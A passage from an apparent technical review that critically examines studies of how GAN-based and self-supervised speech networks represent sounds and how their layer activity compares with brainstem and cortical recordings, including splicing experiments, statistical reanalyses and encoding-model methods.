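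They conclude that the columns can function as interchangeable units, because each has the same effect on its surroundings whichever word it comes from. But a unit for a vowel should not produce an s, so they suggest that some channels in these columns encode an s that does not appear when the column is alone. Testing 64 channels at a time supports this, because some sets produced only a vowel, others only a hiss, and others a mixture.

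The network's design explains much of the rest. A row of three identical columns contains no information about order. The later layers apply the same filters everywhere, so an endless row of identical columns would produce a sound that repeats every 64 ms. With only three columns, only the ends of the row can make the beginning of the sound different from what follows.

*Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in image generators. Convolutional layers usually treat everything beyond the edge of their input as zero, which gives the network a cue to position near the edges. When Xu and colleagues filled the input of one generator with a single repeated value, the images still had structured borders. When they removed these zeros, one colour or pattern covered the whole image. They found that DCGAN, the image generator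 WaveGAN is based on, also relies on these cues.

Edges explain why the sound changes over time, but not why it begins with an s. The s may come from the overlap between columns. With the filters that Donahue and colleagues specify, one column can affect up to 8,185 samples, or just over half a second, including sound before its own position. A column fed in alone yields only 64 ms of output, from the middle of this range. A row of three yields 192 ms, and the start of that output includes sound that the second and third columns contribute ahead of their own positions. In both "suit" and "greasy", an s comes before the vowel.

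Šegedin and Beguš recognise that the overlap contributes to the effect. But they spliced only vowels that follow an s, so they could not tell whether the s is specific to these columns or the later layers tend to begin any short sound with a hiss. The second is plausible because hissing sounds are common in the training words. "Ask", "greasy" and "suit" contain an s, "wash" ends in a similar sound, and Beguš found s-like noise in about 27% of a sample of recordings of "dark", probably because the next word in the sentence is "suit". Repeating the vowel column from "year" three times would be a simple test. If that also produced an s, the s would have little to do with the vowel's usual neighbours.

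Splicing within a whole word would be a harder test. If the columns are building blocks, replacing the vowel of "suit" with the last vowel of "greasy" should produce "seat", a word absent from the network's training data. This would probably require replacing several columns because of the overlap. A network that stores separate word templates in a common format might also pass, but one whose words have no interchangeable parts would fail.

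The training data could explain these traces of s more simply than the exemplar theories that Šegedin and Beguš mention. Among the nine words, the vowel of "suit" occurs only in that word and always follows an s, so nothing in the data required the network to separate the two. A more abstract system could also leave traces of neighbouring sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes that networks such as HuBERT represent the previous, current and next sound in separate parts of their activity at each moment. A column for a vowel could likewise contain an entry for "preceding s", built from the same parts as any other s. Comparing the channels that produce the s before the vowel in "suit" with those that produce the s after the vowel in "ask" could test this in a ciwGAN.

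### Networks that have to share

A ciwGAN gives every word its own code, so sharing between words is optional. A fiwGAN has fewer code variables than words, and its first layer adds up the weights of all the variables that are switched on. Most variables are therefore used in many words, and the words cannot all have their own weights.

Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, trained a fiwGAN with nine binary variables (512 possible codes) on 757,120 recordings of 508 words. They then gave the Q-network 10,914 new recordings to classify. Some codes corresponded fairly well to words. For 4 of 20 randomly chosen words, the Q-network assigned the word's most common code to that word more often than to any other word. But words that shared a code often sounded alike. For example, the Q-network assigned one code most often to "still", but also to "state",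 "stand", "stood" and "story".

Three of the nine variables were related to whether a word began with s. When all three were 0, 47.9% of the words began with s, compared with 5.0% when all three were 1. Beguš and Zhou then raised these variables together from 0 to 3 in the generator, keeping everything else constant. In 11 of 20 series, an initial s faded away as the values rose, and in about eight of these the change of consonant was the only major difference. A variable at 0 adds nothing to the first layer's sum, so the s does not come from these three variables, which seem to suppress or replace it.

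This network clearly uses some information about sounds in many different words, but its design made this almost unavoidable. The information also does not correspond exactly to the phoneme, since half of the words with the three variables at 0 did not begin with s.

New words in a network's output are another sign that it shares sounds between words. Beguš had trained a smaller fiwGAN on eight words, including "suit" and "dark", and the code for "dark" sometimes produced "start", although no training word contained the sequence st. He considers this one of the prime examples of productivity in a neural network. However, a t after s has little aspiration and sounds much like a d, so an s before "dark" would already be heard as "stark", and the final t could come from "suit". The network has recombined parts of words, but those parts could be stretches of two overlapping templates rather than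 phonemes. In his five-word ciwGAN, one code produced 84 outputs containing "water", and about 15 of them sounded like "watery", apparently with an ending from "oily". In at least some cases, the same input gave an ordinary "water" or "oily" after further training, so the new word may have resulted from incomplete learning.

The evidence for shared sounds is stronger in large self-supervised networks, which have no codes for words. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether these networks represent features such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that distinguishes b from p and d from t. If voicing is the same feature in both pairs, the network's average activity $r$ for each sound should roughly satisfy

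$$r_{b} \approx r_{p} + (r_{d} - r_{t})$$

Choi and colleagues tested 236 such combinations of English sounds. A combination passed if the calculated pattern resembled the real one more than a randomly chosen different sound did, though less than another instance of the same sound did. In each model's best layer, 94% of combinations passed for HuBERT, 92% for WavLM and 61% for wav2vec 2.0. Only 19% passed with a standard acoustic description of the recordings. WavLM did just as well on recordings from 95 other languages, although about two-thirds of those combinations included a sound absent from English.

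This test has a low bar, because p already resembles b more than most sounds do. A second experiment is more convincing. Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder to turn WavLM's activity back into sound, then added different amounts of eight such features to the activity. As they added more of a feature, the sound changed gradually in the expected direction. For instance, adding more of the feature for high vowels lowered the first formant. (Šegedin and Beguš describe the high front vowels in their network as having a high first formant and a low second one, which is the wrong way round.)

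These networks learned from many thousands of different words, and storing a separate template for each would be very inefficient. A network trained on nine words does not have this problem, so it may store them differently.

### Bypassing the first layer

A ciwGAN uses the same later layers for every word. In *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, Ferenc Šegedin (2025) asked whether these layers learn anything about the order of sounds that does not depend on particular words. He replaced the first layer's output with random numbers and examined the resulting sounds.

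He trained networks on two sets of six words. In one set ("scope", "gasp", "expect", "sticks", "whisky" and "past"), an s never comes directly before a vowel. The other set kept the first three words and added "bossy", "sap" and "six", in which an s does come directly before a vowel. A text-to-speech system produced 300 versions of each word in one man's voice. For each set, he trained a standard network with 1,024 channels in the first grid and another with only eight.

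With random input, the standard networks produced almost no recognisable speech, while the eight-channel networks produced varied sequences of vowels and s-like sounds. The number of latent variables helps explain the difference. Because there are only 100, the first layer's outputs span at most 100 dimensions. A standard grid has 16,384 entries, and on average less than 1% of a random grid (measured by its squared length) lies within those dimensions. An eight-channel grid has only 128 entries, and up to 78% of a random one can lie within them. Random input to the later layers of the eight-channel network is therefore much more like the input they received in training.

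This also means the bypass is less complete than it sounds, because some setting of the latent variables could have produced most of a typical random grid, although many such settings would lie outside the range used in training. The random grids do lack the arrangement of a particular word, which Ferenc Šegedin wanted to remove.

To test for the ban on s before a vowel, he measured the time from the end of each s to the start of the next vowel, which is longer when a consonant such as p or k comes between them. He generated 200 sounds from each network with each method, and used regression on the eight-channel results to estimate the effect of the training words.

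| Input to the later layers | Effect of training on words with the ban | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output of the first layer | 21 ms longer | 13 to 29 ms |
| Random numbers | 13 ms longer | 6 to 21 ms |

The paper reports the first effect and the difference between the two effects, −7.6 ms. The second row and the intervals were calculated from its numbers, assuming the outputs are independent. The difference was not statistically significant (t = −1.35), and Ferenc Šegedin concludes that the bias is equally strong when the first layer is bypassed.

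The data do not support "equally". The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −19 to 3 ms, so the bypass might have removed most of the 21 ms effect or none of it. A weaker conclusion is reasonable, namely that these two networks still differed in the expected direction without the first layer. (The paper also gives a p-value below 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> for the 21 ms effect, which does not fit its t of 5.12. The correct value is below one in a million, so the effect is still significant.)

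That significance applies only to the outputs of two particular networks. Networks trained on the same words can differ because they start from different random weights. With only one eight-channel network per set of words, nobody can tell how much of the 21 ms comes from the words. Training ten networks on each set would settle this. Ferenc Šegedin also marked all the intervals himself, and the paper mentions no precaution to keep him from knowing which network produced each sound.

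It is also unclear whether 21 ms is a large effect, because the paper does not report the same interval for the training recordings. In natural speech, the silence of a p or k alone often lasts more than 50 ms, and in the second set, most words with a vowel after the s have no such silence. The networks may therefore have learned only a small part of the pattern.

Even a reliable effect would not show that the later layers contain a general rule about s. A single column can affect half a second of sound, which is long enough for much of a word like "scope". The later layers could have memorised fragments such as "sco" and "spe", and random input could trigger a series of them. The outputs would then conform to the ban because the fragments do. New combinations that conform to the ban would be better evidence of a rule. "Spo", for example, occurs in none of the training words. The measurements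 cover only the length of the interval, so they do not show whether the network produced such combinations.

### Words and sound patterns in people

Ferenc Šegedin compares the network's first layer to a speaker's vocabulary and its later layers to phonotactics, the restrictions a language places on sequences of sounds. *The UCI Phonotactic Calculator* (Mayer, Kondur and Sundara, 2025) gives the example of "skeef", which is not an English word but could become one. It could not become a Spanish word, because no Spanish word begins with s and another consonant. People can make such judgements about words they have never heard, so their knowledge of sound patterns extends beyond their vocabulary.

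He also argues that the eight-channel network is a more plausible model of a speaker than the standard one. Its later layers produce speech-like sounds from almost any input, so the first layer only has to select among these, much as a speaker chooses among familiar sounds. In the standard network, the first layer has to find the few inputs that do not produce noise. The design argument is sensible, but the experiment did not compare either network with people.

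Research on listeners casts doubt on whether people, with whom the networks are compared, use abstract rules about sounds. People tend to hear an ambiguous sound as one that their language permits in that position. Gow and Nied (2014), in *Rules from Words*, used magnetic and electrical recordings of brain activity to test whether this bias comes from abstract rules, the frequency of sound sequences, or the influence of known words, and the results favoured known words. *Behavioral and Neurodynamic Effects of Word Learning on Phonotactic Repair* reports that teaching adults a few words with forbidden sequences changed how they perceived such sequences, and that brain activity was again more consistent with the influence of words than with a new rule.

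If sound patterns in people depend on stored words in this way, the separation Ferenc Šegedin describes would distinguish his network from people. The network keeps at least some of its bias when the layer that selects words is missing, but a listener who lost access to stored words should lose much of it. The comparison is indirect because these studies concern hearing, and a generator only produces sound.

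People, too, may store words whole as well as build them from sounds. Damera, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a Spoken Word Lexicon in the Auditory Ventral Stream*, played pairs of words to 26 people in a brain scanner. Neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus, so an area that represents separate phonemes should also respond somewhat less to a pair that differs in only one phoneme. An area that represents whole words should respond to such a pair as it does to any two different words. Damera and colleagues found evidence of whole-word representations in part of the left superior temporal gyrus. Invented words produced this pattern only after several days of training.

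*Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* describes how speakers plan the arrangement of phonemes in each word. To do this, a speaker needs a record of which phonemes belong to which word. Separate weights for each word, in a format that all the words share, could serve as that record. Finding such weights in a ciwGAN therefore does not by itself show that the network differs from a human speaker.

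## Direct comparison of network activity with the brainstem's response

Most studies that compare a network with recorded brain activity fit a regression that predicts the brain's activity from the network's. The regression can have hundreds of adjustable weights, which may account for much of a good fit. A more direct method is to give both systems the same sound, reduce each system's activity to a single curve over time, and check whether the curves have the same shape. Beguš, Zhou and Zhao (2023) used this method in *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem* to compare WaveGANs with the human brainstem, an early stage of hearing.

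### Reducing a layer to one curve

Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, reduce a convolutional layer to one curve by averaging its channels at each time step:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lVert C \rVert}\sum_{i=1}^{\lVert C \rVert} C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the activity of channel $i$ after the network has set negative values to zero, and $\lVert C \rVert$ is the number of channels. If three channels have the values 0, 0.6 and 0.3 at some moment, the curve's value at that moment is 0.3. The study of Mandarin tones used the same method to look for pitch.

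Beguš and Zhou tested how well these curves match the finished sound. In 25 outputs of the WaveGAN trained on aspiration, the length of the vowel in the fourth layer's curve was almost identical to its length in the output. In the ciwGAN trained on copied syllables, they correlated the loudness and pitch of each layer's curve with those of the output:

| Convolutional layer | Loudness | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
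| First | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.82 | 0.55 |

They conclude that the generator starts with a rough outline of loudness and adds faster vibrations later. But as in the study of tones, the method could miss pitch in the early layers because those layers have so few time steps.

Averaging also hides what individual channels do, so two layers can have the same average even if their channels behave differently. Beguš and Zhou found that some channels were active mainly during an s and others throughout the syllable, but the same channel could also respond to different properties in similar outputs.

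The method partly resembles recording from the scalp, where an electrode picks up the combined electrical activity of many neurons. A neuron's contribution to the scalp recording depends on its position and orientation, and opposing currents cancel out. In the generator's average, by contrast, every channel counts equally, and channels cannot cancel each other because none has a negative value.

### The brainstem's response to one syllable

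The brain data come from Zhao and Kuhl's (2018) *Linguistic effect on speech perception observed at the brainstem*. Their experiment uses a difference between English and Spanish. Spanish speakers pronounce p with little aspiration, so they usually hear a syllable with a voice onset time of 10 ms as "pa", while English speakers tend to hear it as "ba".

Zhao and Kuhl first tested 29 monolingual English speakers and 20 native Spanish speakers on syllables with different voice onset times. For the brain recordings, they selected people who relied strongly on this cue and whose boundary between b and p matched earlier findings for their language. The final groups were 14 English and 15 Spanish speakers. They watched silent videos while hearing the syllable with a 10 ms voice onset time thousands of times, and electrodes recorded the response. In the listening test, the Spanish group had identified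 this syllable as "pa" 85% of the time and the English group 35%.

The averaged response has one peak for the burst of noise when the lips open and another for the start of voicing. The first peak occurred at about the same time in English and Spanish speakers, but the second came at 29.7 ms in English speakers and 30.6 ms in Spanish speakers. Simultaneous magnetic recordings suggested a source deep in the brain, consistent with the brainstem.

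Listeners with a later second peak were also more likely to hear "pa". But this correlation combines the two groups, which differ on both measures, so it doesn't show that timing predicts perception among speakers of the same language. The selection of listeners may also have made the groups differ more than typical English and Spanish speakers do. Beguš and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with another statistical method and found a significant difference around the second peak (p = 0.015), though not in every time window they tried.

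### Giving the syllable to the networks

Beguš and colleagues trained two WaveGANs on English and two on Spanish. The training sounds were first syllables of words beginning with p, t, k, b, d or g. They took 9,921 English syllables from TIMIT and 20,359 Spanish syllables from DIMEx100, a corpus of 100 speakers of Mexican Spanish.

A generator cannot listen to a syllable, so the researchers searched for latent variables that would make it produce one. Starting from random values, they adjusted the variables over 10,000 steps to minimise

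$$\lVert S(s) - S(G(z)) \rVert_1$$

where $s$ is the syllable from the brain experiment, $G(z)$ is the generated sound, and $S$ converts a sound into a spectrogram. The network's weights stayed fixed. The researchers made 20 sounds with each generator and discarded six English ones in which they could not identify the vibrations of the voice, which left 74.

The discriminator receives sound as input, so it resembles a listener more closely than the generator does. Beguš and colleagues gave it the actual syllable and, separately, the 74 generated ones. They averaged the channels of its first layer, the one closest to the sound, because they assumed that early layers correspond to early stages of hearing.

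When the discriminator received the actual syllable, its averaged curve looked much like the brainstem's response. The correlation was 0.74 for the English networks and English speakers, and 0.77 for the Spanish networks and Spanish speakers. Over one 20 ms stretch, the correlations reached 0.90 and 0.82, respectively.

The researchers then compared the timing of individual peaks. For the burst and each vibration of the voice, they calculated

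$$\Delta t_n = t_n^{\text{sound}} - t_n^{\text{layer}}$$

where the two terms are the times of the $n$-th peak in the sound and in the layer's curve. A more negative value means a later peak in the layer. Several peaks came later in the Spanish networks than in the English ones, as in the brain. Beguš and colleagues put these differences at 0.5 to 1.3 ms, close to the brain's 0.9 ms.

A delay in the brain is the time that signals take to travel and neurons take to respond, whereas $\Delta t_n$ in a network is only a shift along the layer's time axis. One step on that axis lasts 0.25 ms, so the reported differences amount to about two to five steps. The generator computes the layer's activity first and then the sound from it, so that activity is not a response to the sound.

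### Two curves that follow the same sound

The voice in the syllable vibrates 90 to 95 times per second, about once every 11 ms. The brainstem's response and the discriminator's first layer both follow these vibrations, so their curves would share a regular series of peaks even if the brainstem and the network processed the sound in unrelated ways.

A network may not need any training to produce such a curve. Each filter in the discriminator's first layer computes a weighted sum $a$ of 25 consecutive samples $x_j$. The network leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small fraction $\alpha$, which is the same as computing

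$$\phi(a) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,a + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lvert a \rvert$$

In an untrained network the filters' weights are random, so positive and negative sums are equally likely. When we average over many channels, the first term tends to cancel out, but the second cannot, because $\lvert a \rvert$ is never negative. For normally distributed weights, the average of $\lvert a \rvert$ is proportional to

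$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{25} x_j^2}$$

which measures the loudness of those 25 samples, or about 1.6 ms of sound. The layer has only 64 channels, so the cancellation is approximate, but the averaged curve should still rise at the burst and at each vibration of the voice, much as the brainstem's response does.

The correlations of 0.74 and 0.77 are also less direct than they appear, because the researchers calculated them after applying dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses parts of two curves so that similar parts line up. For example, the curves (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same peak one step apart, and their correlation is −0.33. Warping repeats the first value of the first curve and the last value of the second, which turns both into (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and raises the correlation to 1. The paper describes the two signals as highly similar without any transformation.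 This is a fair description of its graphs, which show the curves aligned at the burst with the network's curve enlarged 50 times, but not of the correlations.

Time warping is itself a fitted mapping, although it adjusts timing instead of weights. It removes differences in timing, which the rest of the study measures. The correlations therefore suggest that the two signals have similar shapes, but they do not support the paper's statement that the signals match in timing.

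The correlations also don't show an effect of language, because the paper gives them only for networks and speakers of the same language. The English and Spanish speakers' responses were almost perfectly aligned apart from the second peak, so an English network would probably correlate with Spanish speakers nearly as well as with English ones.

### Which peaks differ, and in which direction

The timing results may be stronger evidence, because the sound wave alone cannot explain why networks trained on different languages respond differently to the same syllable. The table shows how many milliseconds later each peak came in Spanish than in English. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

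| Peak | Brainstem | Generator | Discriminator, generated sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | no significant difference | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Voice, 1st vibration | 0.9* | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2nd | nearly aligned | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3rd | nearly aligned | 0.4 | 0.6* |
| 4th | nearly aligned | 1.0* | 0.0 |
| 5th | nearly aligned | 1.3* | 0.1 |
| 6th | nearly aligned | −0.5 | −0.8* |
| 7th | nearly aligned | 0.9 | −0.1 |

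The brainstem's response differs at the first vibration of the voice, where neither network shows a significant difference. The generator differs at the fourth and fifth vibrations, and the discriminator at the third and sixth. The discriminator's difference at the sixth is in the opposite direction to the brainstem's.

The similar size of the differences is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range for generated sounds includes only significant results. The generator's estimates have a standard error of about 0.3 ms, so a difference must be at least about 0.6 ms to be significant. At the vibration where the brain response differs by 0.9 ms, the generator's estimates are 0.4 and 0.0 ms.

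Beguš and colleagues suggest that the first vibration is weak in the networks' curves and that noise may hide a difference there. They also report a significant difference of 1.2 ms at this point in the second pair of generators. But if the average for both pairs is 0.4 ms, the first pair must have differed by about 0.4 ms in the opposite direction. The regression treats hundreds of peaks as separate observations, although they come from only two networks for each language, so ordinary variation between networks could look like an effect of language.

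The discriminator's response to the actual syllable fits the brain better. On average, the English networks peaked 0.5 ms before the Spanish networks at the first vibration, and they also peaked earlier at the second, fourth, sixth and seventh. Every network received the same sound, but two networks per language were too few for a statistical test. If the order at each of the seven vibrations were an independent coin flip, the English networks would be first at five or more of them 23% of the time.

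The direction of the effect also depends on how the researchers locate a peak. In their January 2022 preprint, Beguš, Zhou and Zhao used the highest point of each vibration in the sound. The differences between languages were significant at several points in both networks, but the peaks came earlier in the Spanish networks, the opposite of the brain, as they acknowledged. For the 2023 version, they first took absolute values of the sound wave, so that a deep trough counted as a peak. Most of the significant differences then had the same direction as in the brain.

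They switched to absolute values because the generator's layer contains no negative values, so a trough in the sound can correspond to a peak in the layer. They add that absolute values reduce the effects of different recording conditions in the two corpora, and that the differences between languages are significant with either method. But even a significant difference is not evidence that the network resembles the brain if it goes in the opposite direction.

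The choice matters because neighbouring peaks and troughs are close together. The main resonance of the vowel "a" is often around 700 Hz, which puts a peak and the next trough about 0.7 ms apart. If the largest swing is upwards in one network's sounds and downwards in another's, the measured timing can change by about as much as the whole effect. Such a difference could come from the recording equipment rather than from English or Spanish, because some equipment turns the wave upside down. Listeners hardly notice this, but a network trained on the recordings could learn it.

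Zhao and Kuhl alternated the syllable with a copy whose waveform was inverted (opposite polarity) and averaged the responses. The 2023 paper mentions no such step for the networks. Researchers could give each discriminator both versions and average the results. If the language difference disappeared, the polarity of the recordings probably caused it.

### Whether the networks respond to voice onset time

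Beguš and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. The stronger is that the way each language uses voice onset time causes the timing difference in both the brain and the networks. The weaker is that exposure to a language affects timing similarly in both, but possibly for different reasons. For example, voice onset time might cause the difference in the brain, while a general difference in vowels might cause it in the networks. The researchers say they are not claiming that people process speech exactly as these networks do.

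The design of the discriminator counts against the bolder reading. Each value in its first layer depends on only 1.6 ms of sound, but the syllable's voicing starts 10 ms after the burst, so no value in this layer can reflect both events. If the gap were 60 ms instead of 10, the layer would respond to each vibration of the voice in almost the same way. Training on English or Spanish may have given the filters different shapes, but they cannot measure the gap. The generator's fourth layer does not have this limitation, because earlier layers give it information about a much longer stretch of sound.

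Repeating the experiment with several voice onset times would test whether the difference between the English and Spanish generators reflects the boundary between b and p. If the difference were greatest near 10 ms, where English and Spanish listeners disagree most, that would support this explanation. If it were the same at every voice onset time, it would more likely come from the vowel or the recordings.

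Beguš and colleagues think an irrelevant artefact is unlikely, partly because the brain's and the networks' curves are so similar overall. This reasoning holds only if the similarity comes from shared processing. If the curves are similar because both follow the same sound, their similarity is not evidence for the much smaller difference between languages.

### Comparing the brain with the sound itself

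One way to test the effect of the shared sound is to include the syllable as a third curve, prepared in the same way as the network's. Let $r_{BN}$ be the correlation between brain and network, $r_{BS}$ between brain and sound, and $r_{NS}$ between network and sound. The correlation that remains after allowing for the sound is

$$r_{BN\cdot S} = \frac{r_{BN} - r_{BS}\,r_{NS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BS}^2)(1-r_{NS}^2)}}$$

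Suppose $r_{BN}$ is 0.74, as for English, and the other two correlations are 0.80 and 0.93. Their product is 0.744, so almost no correlation remains and the sound accounts for the whole match. If the two were 0.50 and 0.90 instead, the remaining correlation would be 0.77, and the network would share something with the brain that the sound does not explain. The values other than 0.74 are invented, because neither the main text of the 2023 paper nor the preprint with its appendices reports a correlation between the brain's response and the sound.

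A separate test with an untrained network would show whether learning contributes to the match. Beguš and colleagues criticise other studies because even untrained models can correlate with the brain, but they include no untrained WaveGAN in the same texts. Millet and King (2021) used this control in *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*. They compared trained networks with the same networks before training, and counted only the improvement as an effect of learning. Training on everyday sounds such as street noise also improved the match with the brain, so even a clear benefit from training might not come from learning a language.

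If an untrained WaveGAN matched the brainstem as well as a trained one, the similarity would come from the sound and the network's design, so it would not show what the network learned from English or Spanish. The match could still be informative, since a layer of simple filters might reasonably approximate early hearing.

### Later evidence on early and late stages of hearing

The comparison of brainstem and WaveGAN appears not to have been repeated with new listeners or more networks. Other researchers have used different methods to test the same idea, that early layers correspond to early stages of hearing. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (2023) reports that successive layers in speech networks correspond to successive stages from the auditory nerve through the midbrain to the cortex. Schönwiesner and colleagues (2021) compared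 speech recognisers with detailed brain scans that included regions below the cortex. Training made the networks more similar to the brain, but every region most resembled the same late layer. The two studies used different networks and measurements, so the correspondence may depend on the method.

*Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* (2025) compared people's brain responses to their native language and to an unfamiliar one. The superior temporal gyrus processed vowels and consonants similarly in both, but its responses to word boundaries, word frequency and typical sound sequences were stronger for the native language. An effect of language on the brainstem's response to a single consonant, well before this stage, is therefore somewhat surprising. It is still possible, because the cortex also sends signals down to the brainstem and the study did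 not measure the brainstem's timing. A replication with unselected listeners would help establish the size of the effect before anyone looks for its counterpart in a network.

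## Predicting activity in the cortex from a network's layers

The comparison with WaveGAN reduced the brainstem's response to a single curve. A recording from the cortex covers many places at once, and none of them obviously corresponds to a particular part of a network. Researchers therefore usually fit a regression, called an encoding model, that predicts the brain's activity from the network's. Most of this research uses speech recognisers and self-supervised networks, because generators such as WaveGAN don't take sound as input.

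### How an encoding model works

Millet and colleagues measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Their procedure is typical:

1. A person listens to an audiobook in the scanner, which takes an image of the brain about every two seconds. Each image is made up of thousands of small units called voxels.
2. The researchers run the same audiobook through wav2vec 2.0 and save the activity of one layer.
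3. Blood flow lags behind neural activity by several seconds. The researchers delay and smooth the network's activity to imitate this lag, then reduce it to one set of values per brain image.
4. For each voxel, a regression finds the weights that best predict its activity in four-fifths of the data.
5. The researchers apply these weights to the remaining fifth and correlate the predicted activity with the measured activity. They do this for each fifth in turn and average the results.

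With hundreds of weights per voxel, an ordinary regression would fit much of the noise in the scans. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the voxel's activity in image $i$, $x_i$ is the layer's activity and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the layer had only one value, its weight would be $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + \lambda)$. With sums of 50 and 100, for example, the weight would be 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with $\lambda = 100$. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on part of the training data.

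Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because scans are noisy. Millet and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling by predicting each person's activity from the average activity of other people who heard the same story. In Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, the ceiling was 0.287 and the network scored 0.214, about 74% of the ceiling. The percentage is lower for explained variance, which is the square of the correlation. The network explains about 4.6% of the variance in these voxels and other people's average activity explains about 8.2%, a ratio of roughly 56%.

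### What the regression can hide

The main alternative, which needs no fitted weights, is to compare tables of similarities. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used both methods on fMRI recordings of 28 people listening to 165 short natural sounds. They tabulated how much the brain's responses to the two sounds differed for each of the 13,530 pairs. They then made the same kind of table from a network's layer and correlated the two.

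Every value in a layer counts towards the layer's table, whereas a regression can give most of them almost no weight. A regression could therefore predict a brain region's activity well from a layer even if most of the layer's activity had nothing to do with that region.

A regression can also convert information from one form into another. Suppose one system holds each number from 0 to 63 as a single quantity, and another holds it as six binary digits. A regression from the digits to the quantity would score a perfect 1 with weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For 100101, it gives 32 + 4 + 1 = 37. Yet the two systems would need different steps to add two numbers. In the other direction, the quantity hardly predicts the last digit (the correlation is about 0.03), because odd and even numbers alternate. Encoding studies usually predict the brain from the network and not the reverse, so they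 would miss this asymmetry.

Similarity tables would reveal the difference in this example, because 31 and 32 are neighbours as quantities but differ in every digit in binary (011111 and 100000). Both methods, however, show only that a network's features and a brain's vary together across the sounds in the experiment. Tuckute and colleagues caution that neither method can show that the features are the same.

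### How much of the match comes from training

As with the brainstem, an untrained network may match the cortex because both respond to the same sound. Millet and colleagues measured this effect by comparing wav2vec 2.0 networks with the same design but different training. Each trained network learned from about 600 hours of sound. The table gives their scores for English-speaking listeners as a percentage of the noise ceiling.

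| Training | Whole cortex | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal sulcus | Inferior frontal gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 13.9% | 66.9% | 21.8% | 15.9% |
| Sounds other than speech | 16.4% | 71.0% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Foreign speech | 17.6% | 73.0% | 29.1% | 21.0% |
| English speech | 18.8% | 74.4% | 31.3% | 22.8% |
| English speech with phoneme labels | 18.3% | 74.2% | 29.8% | 21.2% |

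In Heschl's gyrus, the untrained network reached 90% of the score of the network trained on unlabelled English. Reporting only the 74% score there would therefore give a misleading impression of how much the network had learned. Across the cortex, training on English added 4.9 percentage points. Training on sounds other than speech gave about half of this gain (2.5 points), foreign speech added another 1.2 points, and English a further 1.2. These differences were statistically reliable across listeners, so some of the match depends on learning a particular language.

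Tuckute and colleagues found a larger effect of training. They compared 19 trained networks with a standard model of the auditory cortex, which is a fixed set of filters. All ten networks they trained themselves predicted brain activity better than this baseline, but only about half of the nine networks from other developers did, and some did much worse. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, every network fell below the baseline.

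The two studies may have reached different results because they used different sounds. Tuckute and colleagues averaged the network's activity over each two-second sound, so following changes in loudness within a sound did not improve a network's predictions. An audiobook has pauses and changes in loudness throughout, which even random filters can follow. Shuffled networks also predicted the part of the cortical response that depends on a sound's frequency. Training mattered most for the parts selective for pitch, speech and music.

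Networks trained to recognise speech in background noise predicted brain activity better than those trained on clean speech, and networks trained on several tasks at once predicted it best overall. Some networks that perform an audio task well are therefore poor models of the auditory cortex, which is a reason to doubt that good performance alone makes a network brain-like.

### English and Mandarin listeners

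The most direct evidence about particular languages comes from *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, by Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023). They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the cortex in nine English-speaking patients who were having brain surgery or awaiting treatment for epilepsy. These electrodes can follow changes within hundredths of a second. The researchers could not record from the auditory nerve or the midbrain, so they simulated these stages on a computer.

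Each network was compared with a regression on 208 features chosen by hand, including the spectrogram, pitch and properties of phonemes. A score of 1 means the network explained as much variance as these features did.

| Stage of hearing | Source of the data | Best transformer layer of HuBERT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulation | 1 | 1.40 |
| Midbrain | Simulation | 1 | 1.76 |
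| Primary auditory cortex | Electrodes | 1 | 1.03 (not significantly above 1) |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Electrodes | 10 | 1.23 |

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that successive layers match successive stages of hearing, because the primary auditory cortex does not fit the pattern. All of HuBERT's transformer layers predicted its activity about equally well, and none did significantly better than the hand-made features. The two highest scores are for simulated neurons rather than measurements of a listener, so they show that HuBERT's early layers contain information that another computer program also extracts from the sound.

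For the language test, the researchers trained a second HuBERT on Mandarin and recorded from three Mandarin-speaking patients. Patients heard both languages but understood only their own. In both groups, the network trained on the patients' own language predicted their responses better when they heard that language than when they heard the other. In English speakers, the gap between the languages grew from 0.16 in the last convolutional layer to 0.31 in the tenth transformer layer. A regression on the spectrogram alone showed no significant gap in either group.

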